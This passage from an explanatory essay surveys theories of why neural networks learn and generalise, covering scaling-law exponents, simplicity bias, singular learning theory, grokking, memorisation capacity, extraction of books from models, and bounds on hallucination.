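A more demanding test uses the loss at each prefix length separately. If the theory is right, multiplying each loss by $n^{\gamma}$ and dividing the amount of data by $n^{2\beta}$ should make all the curves coincide. They did, and visibly separated when the researchers moved $\beta$ outside its error range. The exception was the LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, whose curves matched best with $\beta$ near 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this difference.

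The prediction has no free parameters, but it is not fully independent of neural networks, because $\gamma$ comes from trained models. Several architectures gave consistent values, as did infini-gram, which is based on counting, so $\gamma$ is probably a property of the text. The fits also appear to treat the loss itself as a power law, without first subtracting $H_\infty$. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that omitting this floor can reduce an exponent to less than half its proper value. The omission should lower the predicted and fitted exponents by a similar proportion, so their agreement still counts as evidence, but it makes 0.185 and 0.141 hard to compare with the Chinchilla value of 0.37.

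With the largest data sets in these experiments, the horizon was only a few tens of tokens. Ten thousand times as much data would extend it to several thousand tokens if the correlations kept falling at the rate measured on TinyStories. They may not, since correlations in WikiText already decay differently beyond about 32 tokens. The theory also does not cover the model-size exponent.

### A power law from data without one

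Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on sequences far simpler than language. They generated a random network of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links, then let a walker step from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour. The sequence of points it visited was the training text. Such a walk contains no power laws, since all points are about equally common and correlations fade exponentially with distance along the sequence.

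The loss of small two-layer transformers still fell as a power of both data and model size, with average exponents of 0.75 for data and 1.03 for parameters. Power laws fitted the results much better than exponential curves. Power-law loss therefore does not require power laws in the data. The exponent also depends on the learner, because counting the walker's steps would give an excess loss that falls as $1/D$, faster than the transformers' loss did.

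This is compatible with Cagnetta and colleagues' work. In a random walk, only the current point helps to predict the next one, so extending the horizon beyond one token does not improve prediction. All the improvement comes from learning within the horizon, which their general formula describes with $\delta$.

Another of the experiments is harder to reconcile with their account. Barkeshli and colleagues replaced real web text with output from smaller and smaller language models, ending with one that chose each word from only the previous word. The model-size exponent changed steadily, but the data exponent stayed near 0.5. If long-range structure set the data exponent for real text, we would expect it to change when that structure disappeared. But the two groups measured different things, because Barkeshli and colleagues held model size fixed and included a floor in their fits. Training on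 the same text and fitting the results the same way would show whether they disagree.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues see work of this kind as the beginning of a scientific theory, which they call learning mechanics. The name refers to branches of physics such as statistical mechanics, which predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Learning mechanics would similarly predict averages over a whole network and its training, aiming for accuracy about typical behaviour instead of guarantees for the worst case. Their evidence includes simplified networks whose training they can solve exactly, limits in which networks become infinitely wide, and simple laws that hold across many systems. They write that "we still do not know" what determines the scaling exponents, though they count the work of Cagnetta and colleagues as progress.

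Sceptics object that the field has mostly explained regularities that experimenters had already found, and has been of little use to people who train large models. Some of the field's best explanations did come after the experiments. In 2021, experimenters reported that the steepest curvature of the loss tends to rise during training until it reaches 2 divided by the step size, then stay there. A detailed explanation followed in 2022. The field's main practical success is a set of rules for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones, but sceptics argue that trial and error or a much simpler model would have produced the same rules.

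The formula $\gamma/(2\beta)$ is stronger evidence for learning mechanics because it gives a number that could have turned out wrong. It would be more convincing if someone used it to predict the exponent for a new body of text before anyone had trained models on different amounts of that text.

### Which abilities a given loss brings

Even a perfect scaling law would predict only an average over all tokens. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.000 nats for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a difference of 1.3%. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two models on 19 parts of the Pile, and Chinchilla's advantage ranged from 3% on mathematics problems to 16% on books from Project Gutenberg. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, an improvement of more than 7% over Gopher. The formula can't predict that improvement from the 0.026-nat difference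 in loss. A third model, Jurassic-1, had a higher loss than Chinchilla on 14 of the 16 parts with results for both, but a lower loss on mathematics problems and on chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system.

Learning a rare skill barely changes the average loss. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million, and learning it reduces the loss on those tokens from 5 nats to 0.1. The average loss falls by about 0.000005 nats, over 3,000 times less than the gain from doubling Chinchilla's data. A developer watching the loss curve would not notice whether the model had learned the skill.

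A smooth fall in loss can also produce a sharp rise in a test score. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.8, it produces the whole answer 11% of the time. Raising the probability to 0.95 lowers the loss by only 0.17 nats per token but raises the success rate to 60%.

Among the theories of the exponent, only the one based on discrete skills links a loss to particular abilities, because in that theory models learn the most frequently needed skills first. To forecast with it, a developer would need to know which skills text requires and how often it requires each one.

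## Which function training selects

A scaling law can predict a model's loss but not which function the model has learned. Many functions fit the same training data equally well but give different outputs on other inputs, so something besides the data has to determine which one training produces.

### No free lunch

There are eight strings of three bits, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules that assign 0 or 1 to each string. Once a learner has seen the answers for six strings, four rules remain, one for each combination of answers on the other two. If all 256 rules were equally likely at the start, the learner could only guess the remaining two answers.

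The same holds for larger problems. If there are $M$ possible inputs and $n$ of them have been seen, $2^{M-n}$ rules still fit, and exactly half of these give the answer 1 for any unseen input. Averaged over all rules, every learning method therefore gets 50% of unseen inputs right, which is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorem.

A learner that does better than this must have an inductive bias, a preference for some of the rules that fit the data, and that bias must suit the rules that occur in practice. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* therefore argues that nobody can separate what is special about neural networks from what is special about real-world functions, and criticises classical theory for studying learning too generally. In the MIT lecture *NN Generalization*, Isola (2024) likewise recasts the question of why networks generalise as one about their inductive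 biases.

### A preference for short programs

The best-known candidate is a bias towards simplicity. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that uses every possible program for predicting text and gives shorter programs more weight. If program $p$ is $|p|$ bits long and gives text $x$ the probability $p(x)$, the learner's own probability is

$$M(x) = \sum_p 2^{-|p|}\,p(x).$$

The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so for every program $p$,

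$$-\ln M(x) \le -\ln p(x) + 0.69\,|p|.$$

The total loss of Solomonoff's learner therefore exceeds that of any program $p$ by at most $0.69\,|p|$ nats, however long the text. For a one-megabyte program, this is 5.5 million nats, or 0.0000055 nats per token over a trillion tokens. The guarantee doesn't assume that the world is simple, but it is useful only if some program of reasonable length predicts the text well. Nobody can compute $M$ exactly, and the known approximations take exponential time or worse.

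Neural networks may have a milder bias of the same kind, because many parameter settings produce the same simple function. A single unit with two binary inputs, which outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$ and 0 otherwise, can compute 14 of the 16 possible rules. If we draw its three parameters from a standard normal distribution, it gives the same output for all four inputs 55% of the time, though only 2 of the 14 rules do this. Louis (2025), in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, asks why large networks learn instead of just memorising, and discusses an inductive bias towards simplicity. But training doesn't draw parameters at random, so a bias in random networks is only indirect evidence about trained ones.

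### Flat minima and singular learning theory

Another candidate is a preference for flat minima, which are parameter settings where small changes barely raise the loss. These settings take fewer digits to describe, which links flatness to compression. If the curvature of the loss is 100 times smaller along one parameter, that parameter can be ten times less precise, which saves 3.3 bits.

However, curvature depends on how the network represents its function. A ReLU unit with incoming weight $w$ and outgoing weight $a$ computes $a\,\sigma(wx)$, which stays the same if $w$ becomes ten times larger and $a$ ten times smaller. For the loss $(aw-1)^2$, the curvature with respect to $a$ is 2 when both weights are 1, but 200 when $w = 10$ and $a = 0.1$. A sharp minimum and a flatter one can therefore give identical predictions.

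Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, instead measures how quickly the volume of good parameter settings shrinks as the loss approaches its minimum. Smooth changes of coordinates, including this rescaling, don't affect the result. The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which keeps every parameter setting and multiplies its initial weight by $e^{-n \times \text{loss}}$ after $n$ examples. The free energy of a region of settings is the negative logarithm of its total weight, and for large $n$ it is approximately

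$$F = nL + \lambda \ln n.$$

Here $L$ is the lowest average loss in the region. The volume of settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of $L$ shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. Settings whose loss exceeds $L$ by more than about $1/n$ have little weight, so the volume that matters is about $n^{-\lambda}$, and its negative logarithm is $\lambda \ln n$.

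Two models with two parameters each show the difference. Both parameters lie between −1 and 1.

| Loss | Area with loss below $\varepsilon$ | Area for $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | $\pi\varepsilon$ | 0.0003 | 1 |
| $w_1^2 w_2^2$ | $2\sqrt\varepsilon\,(2 + \ln(1/\varepsilon))$ | 0.22 | 1/2 |

The first model is regular, with a single best setting. The second is singular, because its loss is zero along both axes. An example is a network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, when the right output is always zero. If either weight is zero, the output is correct whatever the other weight is. With a million examples, $\lambda \ln n$ is 13.8 nats for the regular model and 6.9 for the singular one. The logarithm in the area formula adds a smaller correction. A regular model with $d$ parameters has $\lambda = d/2$, so the singular model,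 with $\lambda = 1/2$, behaves as if it had only one parameter.

Each new example adds about $L + \lambda/n$ to the free energy, which is also the learner's expected loss on that example. A lower $\lambda$ therefore means better generalisation for the same $L$. The learner may select a region with a higher loss if its $\lambda$ is low enough. For example, if one region's loss is 0.01 nats higher than another's but its $\lambda$ is 50 lower, it has the lower free energy until about 54,500 examples, when the learner switches to the more accurate region.

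Critics on LessWrong object that theorems about unlimited data add little to classical theory, which already proves that minimising the training loss over a class of finite VC dimension eventually gives nearly the lowest possible risk in the class. The formula $\lambda/n$ does add a rate that depends on the solution, but it is exact only in the limit and describes a Bayesian learner. Gradient descent follows a single path through the parameters and may never reach the region with the lowest free energy.

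The no-free-lunch theorem applies here too. An engineer could design a network in which a useless function took up most of the parameter space, and the Bayesian learner would then favour that function whenever it fitted the data. The theory does not by itself explain why the functions that take up large regions of parameter space in ordinary networks suit real data.

### Grokking

Researchers identified the functions that training produced in a small network trained on modular addition. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and returns their sum modulo 113, the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 and 50 give 37. Training uses about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon gets all of these right, but does no better than chance on the rest. If training continues long enough, accuracy on the other pairs suddenly rises to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues reported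 this delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what such a network computes. For a few frequencies $k$, it represents each number $a$ by the cosine and sine of $2\pi k a/113$, which places the numbers around a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and trigonometric identities give the cosine and sine of the total. Finally, the network gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

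$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right).$$

Every cosine is 1 for the right answer and, because 113 is prime, less than 1 for any wrong answer. With a single frequency of 1, an answer off by one would score 0.998, barely below the right one. With the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

Early in training, the network memorises the training answers. A table of those answers alone would take about 26,000 bits, while the trigonometric method needs only a few frequencies and works for every pair. Both methods fit the training data almost perfectly, so the training loss alone can't explain why the network switches methods. The cause in this case is weight decay, a penalty that pulls the parameters towards zero and favours the more compact solution. The circular structure develops gradually, and test accuracy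 jumps slightly later, as the network removes what it had memorised.

Modular addition is an unusually clean case, and the network trains on the same few thousand pairs many times. A language model trains on most of its text only once, so it has much less opportunity to memorise first and generalise later. Grokking still shows that gradient training can replace a stored table with an algorithm that nobody programmed.

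### Curve fitting or a search for programs

In March 2024 the programmer Zack Davis argued in *deep learning is function approximation* that people should take the curve-fitting description literally. He thought the word "training" made readers imagine an animal that might turn on its owner. He saw little reason in the mathematics to expect an agent with its own goals to arise inside a network. A straight line fitted by least squares does not contain a representation of squared error, and he saw no reason why a network should contain its loss function either. He thought people were more likely to build agents deliberately, with function approximators as components, although he did not rule out an agent arising inside one. In a later review of the essay, he said that one should think about how a model's outputs interpolate the training data, and he agreed that such systems can be dangerous.

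The commenter who objected that the label leaves out how a network computes its function gave chess as an example. Looking ahead is so useful in chess that a network trained to play well might learn to search through future moves. Another commenter compared Davis's description of a fitted line to calling a tiger just a set of atoms.

These replies weaken Davis's conclusion about inner agents more than his description of training. A network that plans is still a function approximator, so that label alone is no reason to think planning less likely. Davis would need evidence about which functions training favours to support his conclusion.

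Zach Furman argues in a January 2026 essay, which the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) also carried, that deep learning works because training searches for simple programs that explain the data. On this view, training does something like a practical version of Solomonoff's method. He uses "program" to mean a computation built from small steps that each use only a few inputs.

A researcher in program synthesis objected that this only restated that programs are functions. Furman distinguished his claim from the trivial truth that a search for programs is a search for functions. He claims that networks can express almost any efficient computation, and that training still tends to find simple, compositional ones even though the loss has no term for simplicity. Polynomial regression also searches for a function, but only within a narrow class that its user has chosen in advance.

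Furman's direct evidence comes from looking inside networks. Besides grokking, he cites Olah and colleagues, who found a car detector in an image classifier. It combined the outputs of detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. He also argues that a bias towards simple programs would explain the random-label experiment, since a short program can produce the real labels but not the random ones. The mathematics of depth separation fits his view, but it concerns which functions networks can represent, not which ones training selects.

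He concedes that researchers have rarely found such clean structures. He compares them to neuroscientists who study a microprocessor by measuring individual transistors and fail to find the software it runs. The comparison is fair, but it means a failure to find programs would hardly count against his hypothesis. He also identifies two unsolved problems. Parameters vary continuously, so no sharp boundary separates a network that contains one program from a network that contains another. And nobody knows why gradient descent would find good programs quickly when known methods of general program search take exponential time.

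The researcher who had objected reread the essay and was surprised that anyone disagreed with it. He expected networks to find fairly simple solutions with many messy connections, rather than the simplest ones. This weaker claim fits the evidence better, but it leaves open what kind of simplicity training favours.

### A short program that training does not find

Sparse parity is a difficult case for the program view. Suppose the input is a string of 100 bits, and the answer depends on whether 10 hidden positions contain an odd number of ones. The rule fits in a few dozen characters of Python. There are about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ possible sets of positions, and each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones, so 60 examples are almost certainly enough to identify the right set. If the answers contain no errors, linear algebra finds it quickly from a little over 100 examples.

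Gradient training struggles because learning part of the rule does not improve predictions. A network that has found nine of the ten positions still predicts no better than chance, since the tenth bit reverses the answer half the time. At the start of training, the gradient therefore carries almost no information about which positions matter. Modular addition is easier in this respect, because each frequency the network learns improves its predictions by itself.

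A commenter on Davis's essay contrasted sparse parity with predicting the shapes of proteins, which researchers struggled with for decades before neural networks made great progress. This version of sparse parity included occasional wrong answers, so simple linear algebra can't solve it. The commenter asked for a notion of simplicity that makes parity the complicated problem and protein folding the simple one. Program length clearly doesn't rank them that way. Davis replied that a small circuit can still be hard to find among the vast number of similar ones.

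Sparse parity therefore counts against the claim that training generally finds the shortest program that fits. Furman himself suggests that gradient descent may build programs in small steps, passing through simpler programs to reach more complex ones. A bias towards functions that a network can learn piece by piece, with each piece lowering the loss, would explain both grokking and the failure on parity. The curve-fitting view easily allows for this failure, but it would also have allowed for success.

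### Searching for programs with a language model

In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), Singhal, Mishra, Malach and Galanti searched for programs directly by giving a language model, GPT-5-Thinking, labelled examples of an unknown rule and asking it to write programs that might have produced the labels. They ran up to five candidates for each rule and kept the one with the fewest errors on separate validation examples. For comparison, they trained transformers with over a billion parameters on the same 200 examples, which the transformers fitted almost perfectly. The table gives accuracy on new inputs of length 100.

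| Rule | Trained transformer | Program search |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of 10 hidden bits | 50.3% | 100% |
| Brackets of two kinds balance | 51.4% | 100% |
| Number is prime | 58.8% | 100% |
| Number plus 47 is prime | 53.6% | 80.6% |
| Parity of a SHA-256 hash | 49.8% | 50.1% |

A smaller transformer trained from scratch was still at chance on 10-bit parity even after training on 100,000 examples. The finite-class bound guarantees an error of at most about 0.3% for any 50-character program that fits that many examples. With only 200 examples, the same bound is vacuous, so the search did better than this theory can guarantee.

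The data were therefore sufficient, and the difference in results came from the learner's inductive bias. A search through all programs of 20 characters would cover about $10^{42}$ candidates. The language model made the search practical by proposing plausible programs first. Its bias came largely from gradient training on human-written text, including much code. Most of these rules are familiar programming exercises, so the results show less about rules that nobody has written down. The drop in accuracy for "number plus 47" suggests that familiarity matters, although 80.6% is far above chance.

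The code for SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, is public and fairly short, so a complete search through programs would eventually find it. The language model fails on it because the output looks random and the examples contain no useful clue pointing to that program.

### What a learner with limited computation can extract

Solomonoff's learner has unlimited time, and it would regard the output of a pseudorandom number generator as simple, because a short program produces it. To a learner with limited computation, the same output looks random. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build this difference into the definition of information. Among all probabilistic programs $P$ that run within time $T$, they choose

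$$P^* = \arg\min_P \Big\{ |P| + \mathbb E\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big] \Big\},$$

where $X$ is the whole dataset. The length of $P^*$ is the dataset's epiplexity, the amount of structure that the limited learner can extract. The second term, evaluated at $P^*$, is the time-bounded entropy, which is whatever still looks random. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, pseudorandom bits have almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

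Finzi's team illustrated this with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed local rule. They trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The models learned rule 15 quickly, since it produces a simple repeating pattern, and made no progress on rule 30, which looks random. With rule 54, which produces moving shapes that collide, the loss kept falling slowly. All three rules are equally short, so the length of the program that generates the data doesn't determine how much a limited learner can learn from the data.

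The shortest program may also take too long to run. In another experiment with rule 54, the epiplexity of a transformer that predicted the final row directly rose as it was given more compute. Above a certain amount of compute, a model that worked through the intermediate steps suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped, probably because the model had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. Below that amount, a longer program full of shortcuts was the better choice. This qualifies Furman's hypothesis, because the simplest program that a network has enough compute to run may be much more complicated than the process that generated its data.

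A predictor may also need abilities that the data's source never used. The writer of a murder mystery can choose the culprit first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the culprit's name has to reason from the clues. Finzi and colleagues tested a mathematical version of this with random sequences of eight symbols. The prompt gave only some of the probabilities that governed each sequence. The models learned to use these and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence, although the program that generated the data did no estimating. Measured epiplexity was higher when the models needed both abilities than when they needed only one.

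Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods reuses the estimate from the compression bounds, the area under the loss curve above the final loss. This estimate can differ greatly from the value given by the definition, because the definition limits how long a program may run, while the estimate also depends on whether training can find the program. For example, sparse parity has a short, fast program, so by definition its labels contain a little structure and no randomness once the input is known. A network that failed to learn the rule would make the labels look entirely random.

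With this caveat, the estimates suggest why text is such useful training data. In a comparison of web text, chess games and small images, text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest, and over 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable to the models. Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information in each dataset.

The order of the data also mattered. Finzi and colleagues trained one model on chess games written as a list of moves followed by the final board, and another on the same games with the board first. The board-first data was harder to predict, so it gave a higher loss, but it also gave a higher epiplexity, which measures how much structure a model has learned. After further training, the two models did equally well at chess puzzles, but the board-first model was much more accurate at judging which side had the advantage. Finzi and colleagues caution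 that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular new task, because the task may not need that structure.

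## Memorisation and facts that no pattern predicts

Some data that looks random to a learner is still worth remembering. No rule predicts a person's birthday from their name, so a model can reliably give the right date only if it stored the date during training. When many cases are rare, a learner that doesn't store them also does worse on new data. Textbooks usually treat storing individual examples as a fault, on the grounds that the details don't help with new cases.

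### Why rare cases are worth storing

The argument comes from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019). In an example with invented numbers, a learner has 1,000 labelled photographs of beetles and must name the species in new ones. Common species make up 40% of all photographs. Another 500 uncommon species each account for one photograph in 1,000. The remaining 10% of photographs show 100,000 extremely rare species, each with a share of one in a million.

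On average, about 184 of the uncommon species and 100 of the extremely rare ones will appear exactly once in the training photographs. If one stored example is enough to recognise a species, storing the 184 uncommon ones raises accuracy on new photographs by about 18 percentage points, while storing the other 100 adds only 0.01 points. The learner can't tell the two groups apart, because it has seen each species once and has no other sign of how common it is. It therefore has to store them all to get the gain from the uncommon ones.

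The same reasoning can justify storing a wrong label. If a species appears only once and its label is wrong, that label is usually still the learner's best guess. If there are 50 photographs of the species, the learner can spot a single wrong label because it disagrees with the other 49.

Feldman also works through a more realistic case with 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, where the $i$-th most common group has frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples come from groups that appear only once in the data. With ten equally common labels, the error rate is about 15% for the best possible learner and about 7 percentage points higher for one that doesn't fit these single examples.

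Feldman defines a learner as having memorised an example's label if it is much more likely to predict that label when the example is in the training set than when it is left out. This difference in probability, averaged over all examples, equals the generalisation gap in expectation. By the same reasoning, a language model with nearly equal training and test losses has memorised little of its average training document, although it may have memorised a few documents completely.

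Feldman's evidence includes results from differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the model. A model trained this way reached 82.7% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8% for the same model trained ordinarily. Private training also adds noise, so the lack of memorisation may explain only part of the difference. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes further proofs that rare examples must be memorised, but says it is unclear how far they apply to typical datasets.

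### Measuring capacity in bits

A model that reproduces a training sentence has not necessarily stored it. If the sentence gives the value of $2^{100}$, for instance, the model might have calculated it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by comparing the trained model with a reference model that approximates the true distribution of text. They convert probabilities into compressed lengths and define the memorised part of a text $x$ as

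$$\text{mem}(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\{q_{\text{model}}(x),\; q_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{q_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

If a sentence takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it. Whatever the reference model predicts equally well counts as generalisation.

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held exactly 704 bits. The models stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total amount they stored levelled off roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, averaging 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit. Morris and colleagues give an overall estimate of 3.6. Gradient descent may miss better ways of storing the data, so these figures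 are lower bounds on capacity.

How much a model can memorise per parameter depends on the task. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the experiment with random labels and found about 0.8 bits. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2.0 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of parameters added to a pretrained model.

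Morris and colleagues cite a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. If 3.6 bits per parameter holds at that scale, the model's capacity is 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or about 0.002 bits per training token. The entropy of text is about 2.6 bits per token under the corrected Chinchilla formula, so the model could store at most about 11 billion tokens word for word, if it used all its capacity for this. That is roughly 85,000 novels, or less than 0.1% of its training text.

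Morris and colleagues also trained models on carefully deduplicated web text. When the training set was very small, the models could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. Once the data exceeded a model's capacity, double descent appeared and the loss on new text began to fall. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each example separately has to share information between examples, and that this leads to generalisation. With the largest training sets, the models completed training sequences almost exactly as often as sequences they had never seen, so the remaining successes came from generalisation.

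### Extracting books from trained models

Average memorisation rates over deduplicated text are a poor guide to how much of a particular work a model has memorised. The usual test gives a model 50 tokens from its training data and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report in *How much more extraction risk do we find* that also counting near-verbatim continuations reveals significantly more memorised text. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper's team tested models with publicly available parameters on 200 books. The amount memorised varied widely with the model and the book, and in extreme cases the researchers could get a model to generate an entire book almost word for word.

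Commercial chatbots can do this too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports tests of four of them in August and September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word-for-word*, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel on request and Grok 3 produced 70.3%, counting only matching passages of at least 100 words. The longest unbroken passage was 9,070 words. None of the four models could continue a novel published after their training data ended.

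Generalisation cannot explain a match of 9,070 words. If a model had not been trained on the book and predicted it as well as the entropy estimate allows, its chance of generating such a passage would be around 1 in $10^{9{,}000}$. A whole novel takes up only about 0.001% of the capacity of the 8-billion-parameter model, so a model can store some books while storing almost nothing about the average web page. Repetition probably helps determine which books a model stores, because popular novels appear online in many copies and quotations.

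The extraction figures are a loose lower bound on memorisation, since a model may have stored text that a given prompt doesn't bring out. Lawyers disagree about what it means for a model to contain a book. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, explain that a model's parameters hold statistical relationships strong enough to regenerate a work with some probability, whereas a database stores the work as a file. They expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward.

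### From generating statements to classifying them

A birthday takes 8.5 bits to store once the name is given, so the 8-billion-parameter model could in principle store over 3 billion. The training data is a tighter limit, because it omits many people's birthdays. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses these omissions to derive a lower bound on hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

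They first show that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Divide all plausible statements into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and suppose the training text contains only valid ones. Now imagine a classification test in which half the items are statements from the training distribution $p$ and half are errors picked uniformly at random from $E$. Any language model $q$ can take this test by accepting a statement when its probability is above $1/|E|$. If $A$ is the set of accepted statements, the classifier's error rate satisfies

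$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} = p(\text{not } A) + \frac{|A \cap E|}{|E|}.$$

Each accepted error has a model probability above $1/|E|$, so the second term is at most $q(A \cap E)$, the probability that the model generates an accepted error.

For the first term, let $\delta = |q(A) - p(A)|$. Then $p(\text{not } A)$ is at most $q(\text{not } A) + \delta$. The rejected statements consist of errors and at most $|V|$ valid statements, each with a model probability of at most $1/|E|$. Adding the two terms gives

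$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\text{err} = q(E)$ is the probability that the model generates an error.

The quantity $\delta$ measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model generates statements from $A$ with how often the training text contains them. Kalai and colleagues expect it to be small after pretraining. If the model gave $A$ too little probability, raising the probability of every statement in $A$ by the same factor would lower the loss, so training should remove the mismatch. They also point to OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

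### The case of birthdays

Suppose each birthday is random and independent of the others, every birthday statement has the same form, and new questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. For a person absent from the training data, the classifier cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones. If it accepts $k$ of the 365 dates, it rejects the true one with probability $1 - k/365$ and accepts about $k/365$ of the wrong ones. These two error rates add up to about 1 for any $k$, so $2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is at least about the probability that a new birthday statement is about someone whose birthday is not in the training data.

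Alan Turing found a way to estimate this probability without knowing who is missing. In a randomly ordered list of $N$ birthday statements, the last one introduces a new person exactly when that person appears only once in the list. Every position has the same chance of holding a statement about someone who appears once, so the probability that the last statement introduces a new person equals the expected share of such statements. If 200 of 1,000 statements are about people who appear once, about 20% of further statements will be about people missing from the list.

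With $s$ for this share, the full bound for birthdays is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

which holds with probability at least 99%. If $s$ is 20% and there are 100 million statements, a perfectly calibrated model makes errors at least 18% of the time. With only 10,000 statements the third term is 0.9, and the bound is useless.

The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If the other 800 statements in the small example were about ten celebrities, 95% of the people would appear once. Even if the bound holds, the model may have stored the birthday of everyone who appears once, because the number of such people only indicates how many other birthdays are missing. The same estimate applies to Feldman's realistic case. There, 17% of examples are alone in their group, which suggests that about 17% of new examples will come from unseen groups.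 Guessing among ten labels for those examples is wrong 90% of the time, which gives his 15% error rate.

### Why a model may abstain instead

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated if the training text usually gives the date. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that keep the calibration they acquire in pretraining. Post-training can teach a model to abstain.

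"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that common tests discourage models from admitting uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The paper proposes that test instructions state a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and abstaining scores zero, answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

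*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), their later version in *Nature*, argues that one-off details lead to unavoidable errors but recurring regularities such as grammar do not.

### Objections to the bound

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucinations. They use an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, in which true statements are rare and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In this framework, any model that gives some probability to unseen statements hallucinates with high probability, and more data alone does not change this. The result does not rule out abstaining, because a model can answer "I don't know" without making a new claim.

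In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This assumption leaves almost no probability for new true statements, so scientific discovery would be essentially impossible. They add a set of candidate statements that the known data make plausible but neither confirm nor rule out. If each candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model that proposes them will make, on average, one discovery for every hallucination.

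To test this, they trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and varied the share of facts that appeared once in training. A larger share consistently led to more discoveries, counted as exact matches with results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. This is consistent with the birthday bound, which explicitly assumes independent facts, but it means that the bound applies to fewer facts than it might seem to, because many unseen scientific facts are partly predictable from known ones.

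*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tests the bound on simple models that count short runs of words. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. When that share is 100%, the bound allows a rate as low as 50% only if miscalibration is large, and miscalibration did rise with the share. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples worsened calibration but halved hallucinations in some cases. This supports the predicted trade-off, though in models much simpler than transformers.

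### Memorising and generalising together

A language model can need both memorisation and generalisation to produce a single sentence. When it states someone's birthday, general patterns are enough to predict that a day and a month come next and that the date won't be 31 April. The model needs memorisation only to choose among the remaining dates. Once it has memorised two people's dates of birth, it can use a general rule for comparing dates to work out who is older, even if no training document mentions them together. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) makes the related argument that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of them.

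A model may have enough capacity to memorise all of a small training set, but only a tiny fraction of one with trillions of tokens. A model trained on the larger set can recite a famous novel yet retain almost nothing specific about a web page it saw once.

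## Behaviour that a low pretraining loss does not determine

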